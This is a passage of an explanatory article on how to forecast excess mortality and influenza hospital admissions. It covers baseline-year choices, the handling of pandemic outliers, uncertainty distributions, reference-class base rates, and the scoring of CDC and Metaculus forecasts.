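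A third approach replaces the hand selection with a fixed procedure. *Reconstructing severe acute respiratory infection dynamics from ICD-10 hospital discharge data*, a study of Ecuador, fits the curve to every week, drops weeks more than 1.645 standard deviations above it, and fits it again, for three rounds. Other researchers can repeat this exactly, but it drops only high weeks. Even in data with no epidemics and only normally distributed variation, the first round would remove the top 5% of weeks and lower the average by about 0.11 standard deviations.

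### How the choice of years changes the answer

The choice of years can matter more than the choice of formula. On 5 May 2022, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that Germany had 195,000 excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The World Mortality Dataset, an international collection of death counts, gave 85,123 for the same years. Critics soon noticed that the WHO figure was higher than every earlier estimate.

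Ferenci describes two causes, which the WHO later acknowledged. The first was an adjustment for late or missing registrations, which Germany's data did not need. The second was the baseline, for which the WHO had fitted a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, to deaths from 2015 to 2019. German deaths had been rising, but 2019 happened to be low, so the spline bent downwards at the end. Beyond the last year of data, this type of spline continues as a straight line at its final slope, so the low figure for 2019 led the WHO to forecast falling deaths in 2020 and 2021.

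To find out whether splines were to blame, Ferenci tested the method on artificial data for which he knew the right answer. He generated weekly deaths for 2000 to 2023 from a curve resembling Germany's, with random winter epidemics and summer heatwaves. He then fitted each method to data up to 2019, compared its forecasts for 2020 to 2023 with the simulated deaths, and repeated this 1,000 times. He varied the first year of data and a setting that limits how much the spline can bend.

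The WHO's method performed very badly when the data started in 2015 and flexibility was set to 10, the software's default. The WHO didn't publish its setting, so the default is Ferenci's best guess. The method became acceptable with a flexibility of 5 or less and a longer run of data, and 3 worked best. A rival spline method was more reliable, partly because it switches to a straight line when it has seven years of data or fewer. Splines can work, but five years of data are too few to distinguish a real bend in the trend from one mild winter.

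Simpler methods were also sensitive to the choice of first year. An average or a straight line fitted to data from 2000 onwards gave stable forecasts, but they were consistently wrong because the trend had changed since then. A later start reduced this consistent error but made the forecasts more erratic. Statisticians call this the trade-off between bias and variance, and the best compromise depended on the true course of deaths. When Ferenci simulated deaths that followed a straight line, the average had about 14 times the squared error of the linear method. When there was no long-term change, the average was the most accurate. When deaths rose and then fell, every method did badly, and the linear method did worst. These are best-case results because they use the best start year for each method, which a forecaster in 2019 could not have known.

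Older data can help with the choice. In *Meaning and prediction of 'excess mortality'* (2024), a paper from LMU Munich, Gill, Kehler and Schneider tested straight-line forecasts of annual deaths in 31 European countries before COVID-19. For each year, they fitted a line to the preceding years, extended it by one year and compared the result with actual deaths. They repeated this with lines based on two to nine years, and with the four- and five-year averages that Eurostat and the OECD use. The average error in the table measures the size of the misses, regardless of whether the forecasts were too high or too low. The bias takes direction into account and covers the last five years before the pandemic. A positive bias means that the forecasts were too low.

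| Method | Average error | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2-year trend | 4.54% | 0.23% |
| 3-year trend | 3.33% | 0.20% |
| 5-year trend | 2.77% | 0.32% |
| 7-year trend | 2.69% | 0.78% |
| 9-year trend | 2.72% | 1.24% |
| 4-year average | 3.07% | 2.43% |
| 5-year average | 3.38% | 2.86% |

Gill and colleagues chose the five-year trend as a compromise between the two measures. There is strong evidence for using a trend rather than an average, because the five-year average has nine times the bias. The evidence for exactly five years is weaker, since the average errors for trends of five to nine years differ by less than 0.1 percentage points and each has a margin of uncertainty of 0.13. The results also weight all countries equally, even though tiny ones such as Liechtenstein, with 38,000 inhabitants, have big percentage swings from year to year by chance alone.

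The five-year trend still fails at turning points. German deaths rose until the mid-1970s, fell until the mid-2000s and then rose again, and the trend forecasts were too high around 1970. A method that does well on average over half a century can also do badly in the particular year being studied. Gill and colleagues point out that high deaths in 2015 and low deaths in 2019 made the German trend for 2015 to 2019 too flat. Their own baseline for 2020 and 2021 uses the same five years, so it has the same problem as the WHO's baseline, in a milder form.

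Severe influenza in 2015 affected much of Europe. Nepomuceno and colleagues warn that including that year raises the baseline. This is true of a plain average, but if the forecaster extends a straight line from 2015, the bad first year lowers the baseline, as in the invented example. Across the 26 countries they studied, changing the reference period from 2015–19 to 2010–19 or 2017–19 changed estimated excess mortality in 2020 by between 0.1 and 55 deaths per 100,000 people. Rankings also changed. With age-standardised rates, Lithuania had the eleventh-highest excess when they used a plain average and the highest when they added a trend.

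In the UK, whether a year had excess deaths can depend on the length of the baseline. ONS statisticians recalculated excess deaths for 2023 using their new model with baselines of different lengths. The published five-year baseline gives 10,994 excess deaths, a six-year baseline gives 15,417 and a seven-year baseline gives 14,880. With a four-year baseline, deaths were 11,386 below the expected number, and with a three-year baseline they were 17,932 below. This is mainly because deaths were unusually low in 2019 and high from 2020 to 2022. A short baseline contains little besides that jump, so the trend line is steep and the expected number for 2023 is high.

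The published 95% confidence interval for the 2023 excess is 8,719 to 13,269 deaths. Adding or removing a single year of data moves the estimate outside that range. The interval accounts for uncertainty in the model's coefficients given the five years chosen, but not for uncertainty about the choice of years, so it greatly understates the full margin of error.

The same jump in deaths affected the figures for 2024. The model's expected number of deaths in England and Wales up to 20 September was 444,865, slightly more than the number registered in the same weeks of 2020, when the pandemic began. ONS staff noted that the resulting shortfall of 32,114 deaths was about what they would expect given that year's low death rates, even though the expected total looks absurd. They were reluctant to lengthen the baseline, since six years would still include the jump, and changing the method because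 of one odd-looking result would mean using the output to choose the input. Nafilyan (2025) explained in *Excess deaths* that the ONS kept five years after hearing from the review panel. The ONS was still working on intervals that would cover more of the uncertainty.

### What to do with unusual years

Anyone who uses recent data now has to decide whether to keep the pandemic period, drop it or give it less weight. UK statisticians have changed their minds about this, which affected the published figures for excess deaths.

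The ONS's old method dropped the whole of 2020, so the average for 2023 came from 2017 to 2019, 2021 and 2022, as The Independent reported. The new method drops only the months in which COVID-19 was the underlying cause of at least 15% of deaths (April and May 2020, and November 2020 to February 2021). The old method gives 31,442 excess deaths in the UK in 2023, and the new one gives 10,994. Both use the same count of actual deaths, so the expected number is 20,448 higher under the new method.

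Only part of that difference comes from the treatment of the pandemic. The new method also allows for population growth and ageing, which raises the expected number every year. But the ONS says that dropping months instead of the whole of 2020 made a notable contribution in 2022 and 2023. For 2022, however, the new method gives a higher figure than the old one, with 43,456 excess deaths compared with 38,960.

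Dropping only the worst months of an epidemic can set the baseline too low. Some people who die in an epidemic would otherwise have died within the next year or so, so deaths may be unusually low afterwards, and those low months stay in the data. Statisticians could instead drop the whole disturbed period. *Weekly all-cause mortality surveillance* (2026), a British government report, describes a baseline that excludes March 2020 to March 2022. This removes more of the after-effects, but it also discards two years of information about how the population was changing.

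As a further safeguard, the ONS leaves a one-year gap between the data and the forecast. For January 2024, the data run from February 2018 to January 2023. A new epidemic therefore does not affect the expected deaths for the months just after it, and statisticians have about a year to decide how to treat it before it enters the data. The drawback is that they have to extend the trend further beyond the data.

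How to treat the pandemic years depends on what the forecast is for. During the pandemic, officials wanted to know how many people had died because of it, so they needed a baseline from a world without COVID-19. For later years, OHID, the UK government's health improvement office for England, wanted to monitor mortality from month to month, so it switched to a baseline from the most recent five years, updated monthly and excluding the worst pandemic months. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Excess mortality methodology* goes further and argues that COVID-19 deaths are "now part of the baseline mortality environment". This is convincing for a forecast of next winter, because people will die of COVID-19 then too. But it is a reason to include COVID-19 deaths at their present level, and gives little reason to include the peaks of 2020 and early 2021.

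Influenza poses the opposite problem, because its unusual season, 2020–21, had almost no cases. CDC researchers left out only that season when they classified past influenza seasons by severity. The CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* left out both 2020–21 and 2021–22 when comparing the timing of influenza peaks. Both choices are defensible, because there was too little influenza in 2020–21 to classify, and 2021–22 had a very late peak while influenza circulation was still recovering. But omitting 2021–22 makes the timing of influenza look more regular than it has been.

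US hospital admissions show how much these decisions can matter. The CDC's rates per 100,000 people were 102.9 in 2017–18, 63.6 in 2018–19, 66.0 in 2019–20, 13.3 in 2021–22, 62.1 in 2022–23 and 79.6 in 2023–24. Suppose a forecaster in autumn 2024 had used these seasons to predict the next one, counting 2020–21 as zero.

| Seasons used | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 55.4 | 63.6 |
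| Without 2020–21 | 64.6 | 64.8 |
| Without 2020–21 and 2021–22 | 74.8 | 66.0 |

The average rises by more than a third as the two seasons drop out, while the median, the middle value, barely changes. The median gives unusual seasons less weight without anyone having to decide which ones they are. Robust regression does something similar for a curve like Serfling's by reducing the influence of points far from the curve. Muscatello and colleagues used it on weekly deaths in New South Wales instead of removing epidemics by hand. The result depends less on judgement, but giving high weeks less weight also tends to put the curve below the average winter. The median is the wrong figure for a hospital that needs to know its average number of admissions, including the occasional terrible year.

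None of the six forecasts in the table is close to the actual 2024–25 rate of 127.1, which was about twice the median forecasts. Treating the two quiet seasons differently could not have fixed this, because the highest earlier rate was 102.9. The best estimate for an ordinary season is a poor guide to how bad a season can be.

A forecaster may therefore drop an outlier when estimating an ordinary season, but must keep it when estimating the chance of another outlier. The 2017–18 season had by far the highest rate of the seven and was the only one above 100. Leaving it out would be reasonable when describing a normal winter, but it would also lower the estimated base rate of such severe winters from one in seven to zero, just before a season that was even worse.

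The same rule applies to much larger disasters. Severe outbreaks occurred about once every eleven years in Sweden's 160-year record. A researcher who removed them all to get a clean baseline would have no evidence of how often they occur. It therefore helps to keep two datasets, one without the unusual years for estimating the expected curve and a complete one. The complete dataset is especially important if deaths have a heavy tail, because a few extreme seasons may account for much of the average.

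A forecaster can keep an outlier in the record without assuming that it is as likely to recur as any other season. One of the 37 English influenza seasons since 1988 had no real peak, but 1 in 37 would be a poor estimate of the chance that next winter will have none. That chance depends mainly on how likely governments and the public are to take measures like those against COVID-19 again, and a record of influenza seasons contains almost no information about that.

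## Turning the expected number into probabilities

To turn an expected number of deaths into a probabilistic forecast, a forecaster has to estimate how far the actual number could be from the expected one. The two can differ because of chance in individual deaths, differences between seasons, error in the estimated curve, or a model that is wrong altogether. Chance in individual deaths is the easiest to calculate, but for a whole country it is usually the least important.

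### Where the uncertainty comes from

Even a forecaster who knew everyone's risk of dying next week could not say exactly how many people would die. If people die independently, the number of deaths follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The United States has about 60,000 deaths in an average week, so the standard deviation is √60,000, or about 245 deaths. That is 0.4% of the total, and a 95% prediction interval based on chance alone would run from about 59,500 to 60,500. Chance matters much more when the expected number is small. If a hospital expects 25 deaths in a week, the standard deviation is 5 deaths, or 20% of the expected number.

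Winters differ by far more than the Poisson standard deviation of 0.4%. In Ferenci's simulations of German deaths, a winter epidemic raised weekly deaths by at least 12% at its peak. Twelve per cent of 60,000 deaths is 7,200, or 29 Poisson standard deviations.

The ONS figures for the UK, which has roughly 660,000 deaths a year, give a rough size for all four sources of uncertainty.

| Source | Size (deaths a year) | Measure |
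|---|---|---|
| Chance in individual deaths | 800 | Poisson standard deviation |
| Error in the estimated curve | 1,200 | Standard deviation implied by the 95% interval for 2023 |
| Differences between years | 12,500 | Average gap between observed and expected deaths, 2011–2019 |
| Wrong model | 29,000 | Change in the 2023 estimate with a three-year baseline instead of five |

The measures are not strictly comparable, but they differ so much in size that this hardly matters. The 12,500 includes some error in the expected numbers, and the 29,000 is unusually large because deaths jumped during the pandemic. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so combining the first two rows with the third raises it from 12,500 to only about 12,600.

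More data reduces only some of these errors. A longer record reduces the error in the curve if the curve has the right shape. It also improves the estimate of how much winters differ, but it doesn't make next winter any less variable. If the model is wrong, even a very long record may not correct it.

### Why the Poisson distribution is too narrow

Many forecasters use the negative binomial distribution for counts that vary more than chance allows. It treats the expected number as varying from season to season and adds Poisson chance to that:

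variance = μ + μ²/k

Here μ is the average expected number, and a smaller *k* means larger differences between seasons. Suppose the expected number of deaths in a January week varies between winters with a standard deviation of 3%. Then *k* is 1/0.03², or about 1,100. With μ at 60,000, the first term of the variance is 60,000 and the second is 3.24 million, which gives a standard deviation of about 1,800 deaths, compared with 245 under the Poisson distribution. A week with at least 62,000 deaths would be practically impossible under the Poisson distribution, at eight standard deviations above the mean, but would occur in about one winter in seven under the negative binomial.

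Besides using a wider distribution for each week, a forecast of several weeks together also has to account for the weeks varying together, because most weeks are high in a bad winter. Over four January weeks, the standard deviation of the total would be about 3,600 if each week varied independently, but about 7,200 if the same 3% difference applied to all four. In the second case, treating the weeks as independent would make the interval half as wide as it should be.

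The negative binomial is also almost symmetrical, like a bell curve, when *k* is this large. Real winter deaths are skewed upwards, because an epidemic can raise a week's deaths by 20% but nothing ordinary lowers them by as much.

### A worked example with hospital admissions

Imagine a forecaster in autumn 2024 who wants to know whether the coming influenza season will overwhelm a hospital. The ten previous seasons, leaving out 2020–21, had these US admission rates per 100,000 people, according to *Cumulative laboratory-confirmed influenza-associated hospitalization rates*:

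35.1, 64.1, 31.4, 62.0, 102.9, 63.6, 66.0, 13.3, 62.1, 79.6

These are totals for the season, while a hospital runs out of beds in the peak week. But the two are related. In the figures from O’Halloran, Habeck and colleagues, in *Influenza-Associated Hospitalizations During a High Severity Season*, the peak week had about a tenth of the season's admissions in both 2017–18 and 2024–25. A hospital that can take 12 influenza patients per 100,000 people in a week would therefore reach its limit in a season with a total of about 120. (This conversion is rough. In 2025–26 the weekly peak passed 12 even though the season's total was lower than in 2017–18.)

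The mean of the ten rates is 58.0 and their standard deviation, *s*, is 25.6. If the seasons are independent and follow a bell curve, the prediction interval is:

x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The 1 under the root represents the variation of the next season around the true mean. The 1/n accounts for the error in estimating that mean, because the average of *n* seasons has a variance of s²/n. With ten seasons, the root is 1.049, which widens the interval by 5%. The multiplier *t* widens it more. For a 95% interval, *t* would be 1.96 if the forecaster knew the true standard deviation, but it is 2.26 when the standard deviation is estimated from ten seasons. The interval is 58.0 ± 60.6, or from −3 to 119.

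To find the chance of passing 120, the forecaster divides 62.0, the distance between 120 and the mean, by 25.6 × 1.049. The result is 2.31, and the t distribution with nine degrees of freedom gives a 2.3% chance of a value at least that high.

Admissions can't be negative, which suggests that the bell curve is the wrong shape. A common remedy is to take the logarithm of each rate, do the same calculation and convert the ends of the interval back. On the logarithmic scale, a season with twice the usual admissions is as far from normal as one with half. The mean of the natural logarithms is 3.94 and their standard deviation is 0.588, which gives an interval from 13 to 207. The table shows both methods, with and without 2021–22.

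| Method | Central estimate | 50% interval | 95% interval | Chance of passing 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scale | 58 | 39 to 77 | −3 to 119 | 2% |
| Log scale | 51 | 33 to 79 | 13 to 207 | 10% |
| Plain scale, without 2021–22 | 63 | 47 to 79 | 11 to 115 | 2% |
| Log scale, without 2021–22 | 60 | 45 to 78 | 24 to 146 | 5% |

The upper ends of the 50% intervals are nearly the same, so a manager planning for an ordinary winter could use any of the four. But those of the 95% intervals range from 115 to 207, and the choice of scale changes the chance of overwhelming the hospital from about 1 in 43 to 1 in 10.

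The log scale suits admissions better, but it makes the upper end of the range, 207, depend most on the mildest season, 2021–22. That season's 13.3 is very far below the mean on a log scale, which increases the standard deviation, and the method then assumes that equally large departures can happen in the other direction. Leaving out that season lowers the upper end to 146. It is hard to believe that a winter with little influenza should raise the upper end this much.

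The actual rate of 127.1 was above both plain intervals and inside both log intervals. One season isn't enough to establish which method is better, but this result illustrates how the plain scale can make high values look too unlikely.

All four rows also apply the national network's rates to the hospital. If it serves 250,000 people, the plain mean implies 145 influenza patients, with a standard deviation of 12 from chance and 64 from differences between seasons. The combined standard deviation is 65, so chance again adds very little. Local differences could add more, because an epidemic may be more severe in one city than in the country as a whole.

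### The chance of a record season

A forecaster can estimate the chance of a new record without choosing a distribution. The only assumption is that the seasons are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. If there are no ties among *n* past seasons and the next one, the largest of these *n* + 1 seasons is equally likely to be in any position, so the chance that the next season sets a record is 1/(*n* + 1).

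With ten past seasons, the chance of a record is one in 11, or 9%. For comparison, the plain calculation gives a 6% chance of passing the old record of 102.9, and the log calculation gives 14%.

By the same reasoning, the next season has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the highest and the same chance of being the lowest, so the range of the past n seasons should contain it with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). For ten seasons that is 82%, and reaching 95% takes 39 seasons. A 95% interval from ten seasons therefore depends on an assumption about the shape of the distribution, and ten seasons are too few to check that assumption.

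The rule doesn't show how large a new record will be. In autumn 2024 the CDC's network had 13 comparable seasons, so the chance of a record was one in 14, whether the worst plausible season was 105 or 500. The season's total then beat the old record by 24%, and the peak weekly rate reported by O'Halloran and colleagues rose by 32%, from 10.2 to 13.5 per 100,000. Estimating the size of a record requires a model of extremes, such as one from extreme value theory.

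Exchangeability can also fail. If admissions are rising over time, recent seasons are more likely to set records than the rule implies. From 2010–11 to 2024–25, five of the 14 seasons set a record, counting the first. If the seasons were exchangeable, the expected number would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/14, or about 3.3, so chance could easily explain five. The recorded rate also depends on which patients doctors decide to test, so it can change even if the amount of influenza stays the same. Becker's Hospital Review lists CDC estimates of 710,000 total US admissions for both 2017–18 and 2024–25, so 2024–25 was not a record on that measure.

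### Two severe seasons in a row

In August 2025 the CDC predicted that the coming influenza season would be moderate. According to RT Magazine, one reason was that 2024–25 had been a high-severity season, and the CDC had never recorded two in a row since its quantitative assessments began with 2003–04.

The CDC grades a flu season by the worst week for each of three indicators: doctor's visits for influenza-like illness, hospital admissions and deaths. It compares each peak with three thresholds based on past seasons. According to the CDC, an indicator has about a 1 in 2 chance of passing the lowest threshold in a season, a 1 in 10 chance of passing the middle one and a 1 in 50 chance of passing the highest. A season counts as high if at least two indicators peak between the middle and highest thresholds. If all three indicators fall in different classes, the CDC assigns the season the middle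 class, according to its *2025-2026 United States Flu Season*.

CDC's *Past Flu Season Severity Assessments* covers 21 seasons, of which five were low, 12 moderate, four high and none very high. The high ones were 2003–04, 2014–15, 2017–18 and 2024–25. If their order were random, how often would no two be next to each other? Put the other 17 seasons in a row. They leave 18 places for a high season, counting both ends, and the high seasons stay apart if each takes a different place. For *k* high seasons out of *n*, the probability is:

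C(n − k + 1, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For four high seasons out of 21, this is 3,060/5,985, or 51%, and for three it is 73%. A record like the CDC's would therefore appear about half the time even if one season had no effect on the next.

The evidence is weak because the record contained only three seasons that followed a high one when the CDC made its forecast. The outcome of the season after 2024–25 was not yet known. All three seasons were moderate, but so are most seasons. If one season in five is high regardless of the season before, it would take about 14 seasons that followed a high one, with none of the 14 high, for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Collecting that many would take about 70 years.

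The pattern also depends on age group. O'Halloran and colleagues note that 2024–25 was a high-severity season for every age group, and during 2025–26 the CDC classed the season as high-severity for children again.

A large epidemic could still make the next one smaller, because it leaves many people immune. Becker's Hospital Review's *CDC projects moderate flu season* gives a preliminary estimate of at least 47 million influenza illnesses in 2024–25, about 14% of the US population. Even a little extra immunity can matter, because its effect compounds with each round of infection. Suppose each case would normally infect 1.3 other people, but leftover immunity prevents one in ten of those infections, reducing the number to 1.17. One initial case would then lead to about five new cases in the tenth round, instead of 14.

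The CDC has used similar reasoning about COVID-19. Its evaluation of the 2025–26 outlook suggests that immunity from a large summer wave in 2025 may have made the winter wave smaller, though it also lists milder variants and reduced testing as possible reasons. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook* (2026) applies the argument in reverse, warning that states without a substantial winter wave might have more transmission in summer.

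For influenza, the protection depends on which virus comes next. H1N1 and H3N2 were about equally common in 2024–25, and catching one gives limited protection against the other. H3N2 also changes faster than H1N1. In slides from the Center for Outbreak Response Innovation's *CORI Community of Practice November Special Session* (2025), the physician Dan Jernigan lists weaker protection from earlier H3N2 infections as one reason people are more likely to catch it. By December 2025, a new branch of H3N2, subclade K, was spreading in several countries. The CDC kept its forecast of a moderate season but lowered its confidence to low, partly because it did not know how susceptible Americans were to subclade K.

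Hospital admissions are a slightly better test of the immunity argument than the severity labels, because every season has a number. If large seasons tended to be followed by small ones, successive totals would be negatively correlated. For the 12 pairs of consecutive seasons between 2010–11 and 2024–25, the correlation is about +0.5. Much of that comes from the general rise in admissions, but the correlation is still about +0.2 after removing a straight-line trend. With so few pairs, the true correlation could still be moderately negative. The biological case for a milder season is reasonable, but these figures do not strengthen it.

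The CDC also noted in the same slides that severe seasons are less common than moderate ones, which is a better argument for its forecast. Twelve of the 21 seasons were moderate, so "moderate" was the best single guess whatever had happened the year before. The season did turn out moderate on the CDC's scale.

### How the reference class changes the answer

A forecaster who wanted the probability of a high-severity season in 2025–26, not just the most likely class, had to choose which past seasons to count. The table shows four possible choices. Its last column uses Laplace's rule of succession, which *Base Rates and Reference Classes* recommends to avoid estimates of zero. If an event has happened *k* times in *n* trials, the rule estimates the probability that it will happen in the next trial as (k + 1)/(n + 2).

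| Reference class | High seasons | Base rate | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assessed seasons | 4 of 21 | 19% | 22% |
| Ten most recent assessed seasons | 3 of 10 | 30% | 33% |
| Seasons from 2010–11 to 2022–23 with more H3N2 than H1N1 admissions | 2 of 8 | 25% | 30% |
| Seasons following a high one | 0 of 3 | 0% | 20% |

The base rates range from zero to 30%, but Laplace's rule narrows the range to between 20% and 33%. The smallest class changes most. None of its three seasons was high, and the rule raises the estimate from zero to 20%. That is almost the same as the figure for all 21 seasons, so restricting the class to seasons after a high one changes the estimate very little.

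Laplace's rule assumes that every possible probability is equally likely before any data come in, so with no data it gives a 50% chance. That is far too high for a severe influenza season, given that the CDC intended each indicator to pass its middle threshold about one time in ten. A forecaster could start from that figure instead by adding ten imaginary seasons, one of them high, to the record. The first row would then give 5/31, or 16%. The last row would give 1/13, or 8%, but that result depends mostly on the starting assumption because the row has only three real seasons.

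Beck's *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* quotes the nineteenth-century logician John Venn, who wrote that "the more special the series the better", but that a series can become so special that it has too few cases. H3N2 caused 58% of influenza hospital admissions from 2010 to 2019 and H1N1 only 25%, according to Jernigan's slides, so knowing the subtype should help. But the H3N2 class has just eight seasons, and if one more of them had been high, its base rate would have been 38% instead of 25%. The forecaster also has to know the subtype in advance, which was possible by late November 2025 but not in August.

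When an event has never happened, the choice of method matters more than the choice of reference class. None of the 21 seasons was very high, so the plain base rate is zero. Laplace's rule gives 1/23, or about 4%, and the CDC's highest threshold implies about 2%. *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26 Monthly Update* (2025), from Metaculus, a platform that collects predictions from experienced forecasters, put the chance at 3.5%. The estimates of 2% to 4% are close enough that choosing between them would rarely change a hospital's plans.

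### When to depart from a base rate

Beck advises forecasters to stay near the base rate unless the underlying conditions have changed dramatically. People tend to depart from it too readily. In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants read short descriptions of people from a group of engineers and lawyers and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. Some participants knew that the group was 30% engineers and others that it was 70%, but this made little difference to their answers once they had a description. A news report about a mutated virus could likewise lead a forecaster to forget how many mutated viruses caused ordinary winters.

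Forecasters can also stay too close to the base rate, as Beck admits to having done with US inflation early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Inflation had exceeded 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years but in none of the previous 30, so the base rate was either about 20% or zero, depending on the period used. Neither period included much experience of a global pandemic, and inflation then rose sharply. Everyone knew about the pandemic, but it was hard to work out what it would do to prices.

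Between October and November 2025, after scientists reported the number of mutations in subclade K, the Metaculus forecasters raised the chance of a high-severity season slightly, from 21% to 28%. They left the chance of a very high season unchanged, because they considered the evidence limited and gave more weight to past seasons and to immunity from the previous winter. Both figures for a high season are within the range that Laplace's rule gives for the four reference classes. The small adjustment seems sensible, because H3N2 changes often, so a new branch is a reason to expect a somewhat worse season but hardly a reason to set aside the record of past seasons.

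The 2026–27 season gave forecasters a stronger reason to depart from the usual pattern. *The CDC stays quiet on flu* (Goodman, 2026) reported that influenza arrived in the United States weeks earlier than expected. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the cumulative admission rate had reached 2.1 per 100,000 by week 41, in mid-October, compared with no more than 1.0 by the same week in any of the 16 previous seasons. A February peak, the most common in the past, was no longer the obvious forecast. The nearest precedent was 2022–23, which had the second-highest rate in week 41 and peaked in week 48. But that season's total of 62.1 per 100,000 was almost exactly the median for the seasons from 2010–11 to 2023–24. An early start was therefore a much better reason to change the forecast of timing than the forecast of size.

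## How forecasts made before a season have scored

In November 2025 the Metaculus forecasters gave a 28% chance of a high-severity influenza season, and the season turned out to be moderate. We can hardly tell from one result whether 28% was a better estimate than 5% or 45%, because all three made a milder season more likely. Judging probabilities takes many forecasts and a rule for scoring them.

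### Scoring a probability

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so events given a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time. Checking this takes many years when there is only one forecast a year. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance every year for 20 years. If 80% is correct, the event will happen between 13 and 19 times in about 95% of such 20-year periods. If the true chance is only 65%, the expected number is 13, which is still within that range, so 20 years of forecasts might not reveal the error.

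Good calibration is also not enough to make a forecast useful. Imagine ten seasons, two of them severe. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance every autumn is perfectly calibrated, but a hospital manager learns nothing about which winter needs extra nurses. The Brier score takes account of both calibration and the ability to tell seasons apart:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the stated probability, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and forecasting 50% every time gives 0.25. The table shows the scores of three invented forecasters on the ten seasons.

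| Forecast of a severe season | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 0.16 | 0% |
| 60% in three years, including both severe ones, and 5% in the other seven | 0.07 | 56% |
| 0% every year | 0.20 | −25% |

The last column measures skill relative to a comparison forecast, here the base rate of 20%. Skill is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the comparison forecast's score. The forecaster who always said 0% was right in eight years out of ten but still has negative skill, because each forecast that is certain and wrong adds a full point.

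The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If someone believes the chance is *q* but states *p*, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome doesn't have this property. Someone who believed the chance was 20% would expect a difference of 0.32 if they forecast 20%, but only 0.20 if they forecast 0%.

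Hit rates can also mislead, because anyone can reach 100% by issuing a warning for every area. *Evaluating probabilistic dengue risk forecasts from a prototype early warning system* gives a hit rate of 57% for high-risk areas in Brazil in June 2014, the month the football World Cup began, compared with 33% for a forecast from seasonal averages. The higher rate is an improvement only if false alarms did not rise too much.

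Many epidemic forecasters use another proper rule, the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. A probability of 50% scores −0.69, 5% scores −3.0, and zero scores minus infinity. This rule differs most from the Brier score for rare events. If a forecaster gives an event a 0.1% chance instead of 1% and it happens, the logarithmic score is 2.3 points worse, but the Brier score barely changes.

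### Scoring a range

Forecasts of hospital admissions usually come as prediction intervals. Suppose an interval runs from *l* to *u* and should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. Its score is:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance of the outcome outside the interval)

Lower is better. A narrow interval scores well if it contains the outcome, but each unit outside a 50% interval adds 4 points, and each unit outside a 95% interval adds 40. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines *K* such intervals with the error of the median, *m*, where *y* is the outcome:

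WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × (interval score)ₖ] / (K + ½)

For a forecast of a single number, the weighted interval score (WIS) is the distance between the forecast and the outcome. The score can therefore be used to compare a forecast given as a range with a very simple one, such as last year's figure.

### The 2025–26 season

Before each winter the CDC publishes an outlook for hospital admissions from COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). In August 2024 it gave a nearly 80% chance that the combined peak would be similar to or lower than the previous one, according to AHA's *CDC expects similar or lower number of hospitalizations in respiratory disease season* (2024). The benchmark was around 20 weekly admissions per 100,000 people, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *3 factors that could affect virus season*. The peak was 19.5, so the forecast came true, even though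 influenza admissions set a record that winter. This is only mild evidence that 80% was the right probability, because the result would be just a third more likely if the true chance were 80% than if it were 60%.

In August 2025 the CDC expected the next combined peak to be within 20% of the previous peak of 19.5, or between 15.6 and 23.4. The actual peak was 16.6, about 15% below the previous one and inside the range. SDAHO's *CDC releases respiratory illness season outlook* (2025) gives the CDC's confidence as "low to moderate", which isn't a numerical probability, so the forecast can't be given a Brier score.

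Metaculus published more detailed forecasts on 24 October, with contributions from five of its most accurate forecasters. The table compares Metaculus' medians and 50% intervals with the peaks in the CDC's evaluation. All figures are weekly admissions per 100,000 people.

| Disease | Median | 50% interval | Actual peak | Previous season's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 17.4 | 14.7 to 20.9 | 16.6 | 19.5 |
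| Influenza | 9.8 | 8.4 to 11.2 | 13.3 | 13.5 |
| COVID-19 | 4.1 | 2.8 to 5.9 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| RSV | 3.5 | 2.9 to 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

(The CDC's weekly influenza report gives a slightly lower influenza peak, 12.8, which is also above the interval.)

The combined forecast was good partly because large errors cancelled out. Influenza peaked 3.5 above its median forecast, COVID-19 2.1 below and RSV 0.5 below, so the three separate peaks add up to 18.3 instead of the forecast 17.4. The diseases did not all peak in the same week, so the combined peak was 1.7 lower, at 16.6. The cancellation doesn't matter to a manager counting total beds, but the influenza forecast was much too low for someone ordering influenza drugs.

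Errors in the influenza and COVID-19 forecasts might regularly cancel if a big wave of one virus tends to hold back the other. There have been too few winters with both viruses to tell. Without such a link, the errors should add up about as often as they cancel.

The CDC's forecasts for individual diseases had mixed results. It expected the COVID-19 peak to be similar to or higher than the previous one, and in December it still expected a similar peak, but the actual peak was less than half as high. In August it had modelled two scenarios, one in which a variant appeared that could partly escape immunity and one in which none did. The results overestimated the size of the peak, but their median date for it, 10 January, was about a week later than the actual peak. No such variant had become common by early May, but its absence could explain an overestimate only in the scenario that assumed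 one.

The CDC's forecast of a moderate influenza season was correct on its own scale, but peak admissions were only about 1% below the previous season's record, so a manager who took "moderate" to mean a much lower peak would have been badly surprised. A revision can even improve the forecast of a season's peak while worsening the forecast of its severity category. Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook Update January 2026* (2026) raised the expected influenza peak from 9.8 to 10.7, which was closer to the actual peak. It also raised the chance of a high or very high season from 24% to 44%, which worsened the Brier score for that question from 0.06 to 0.19.

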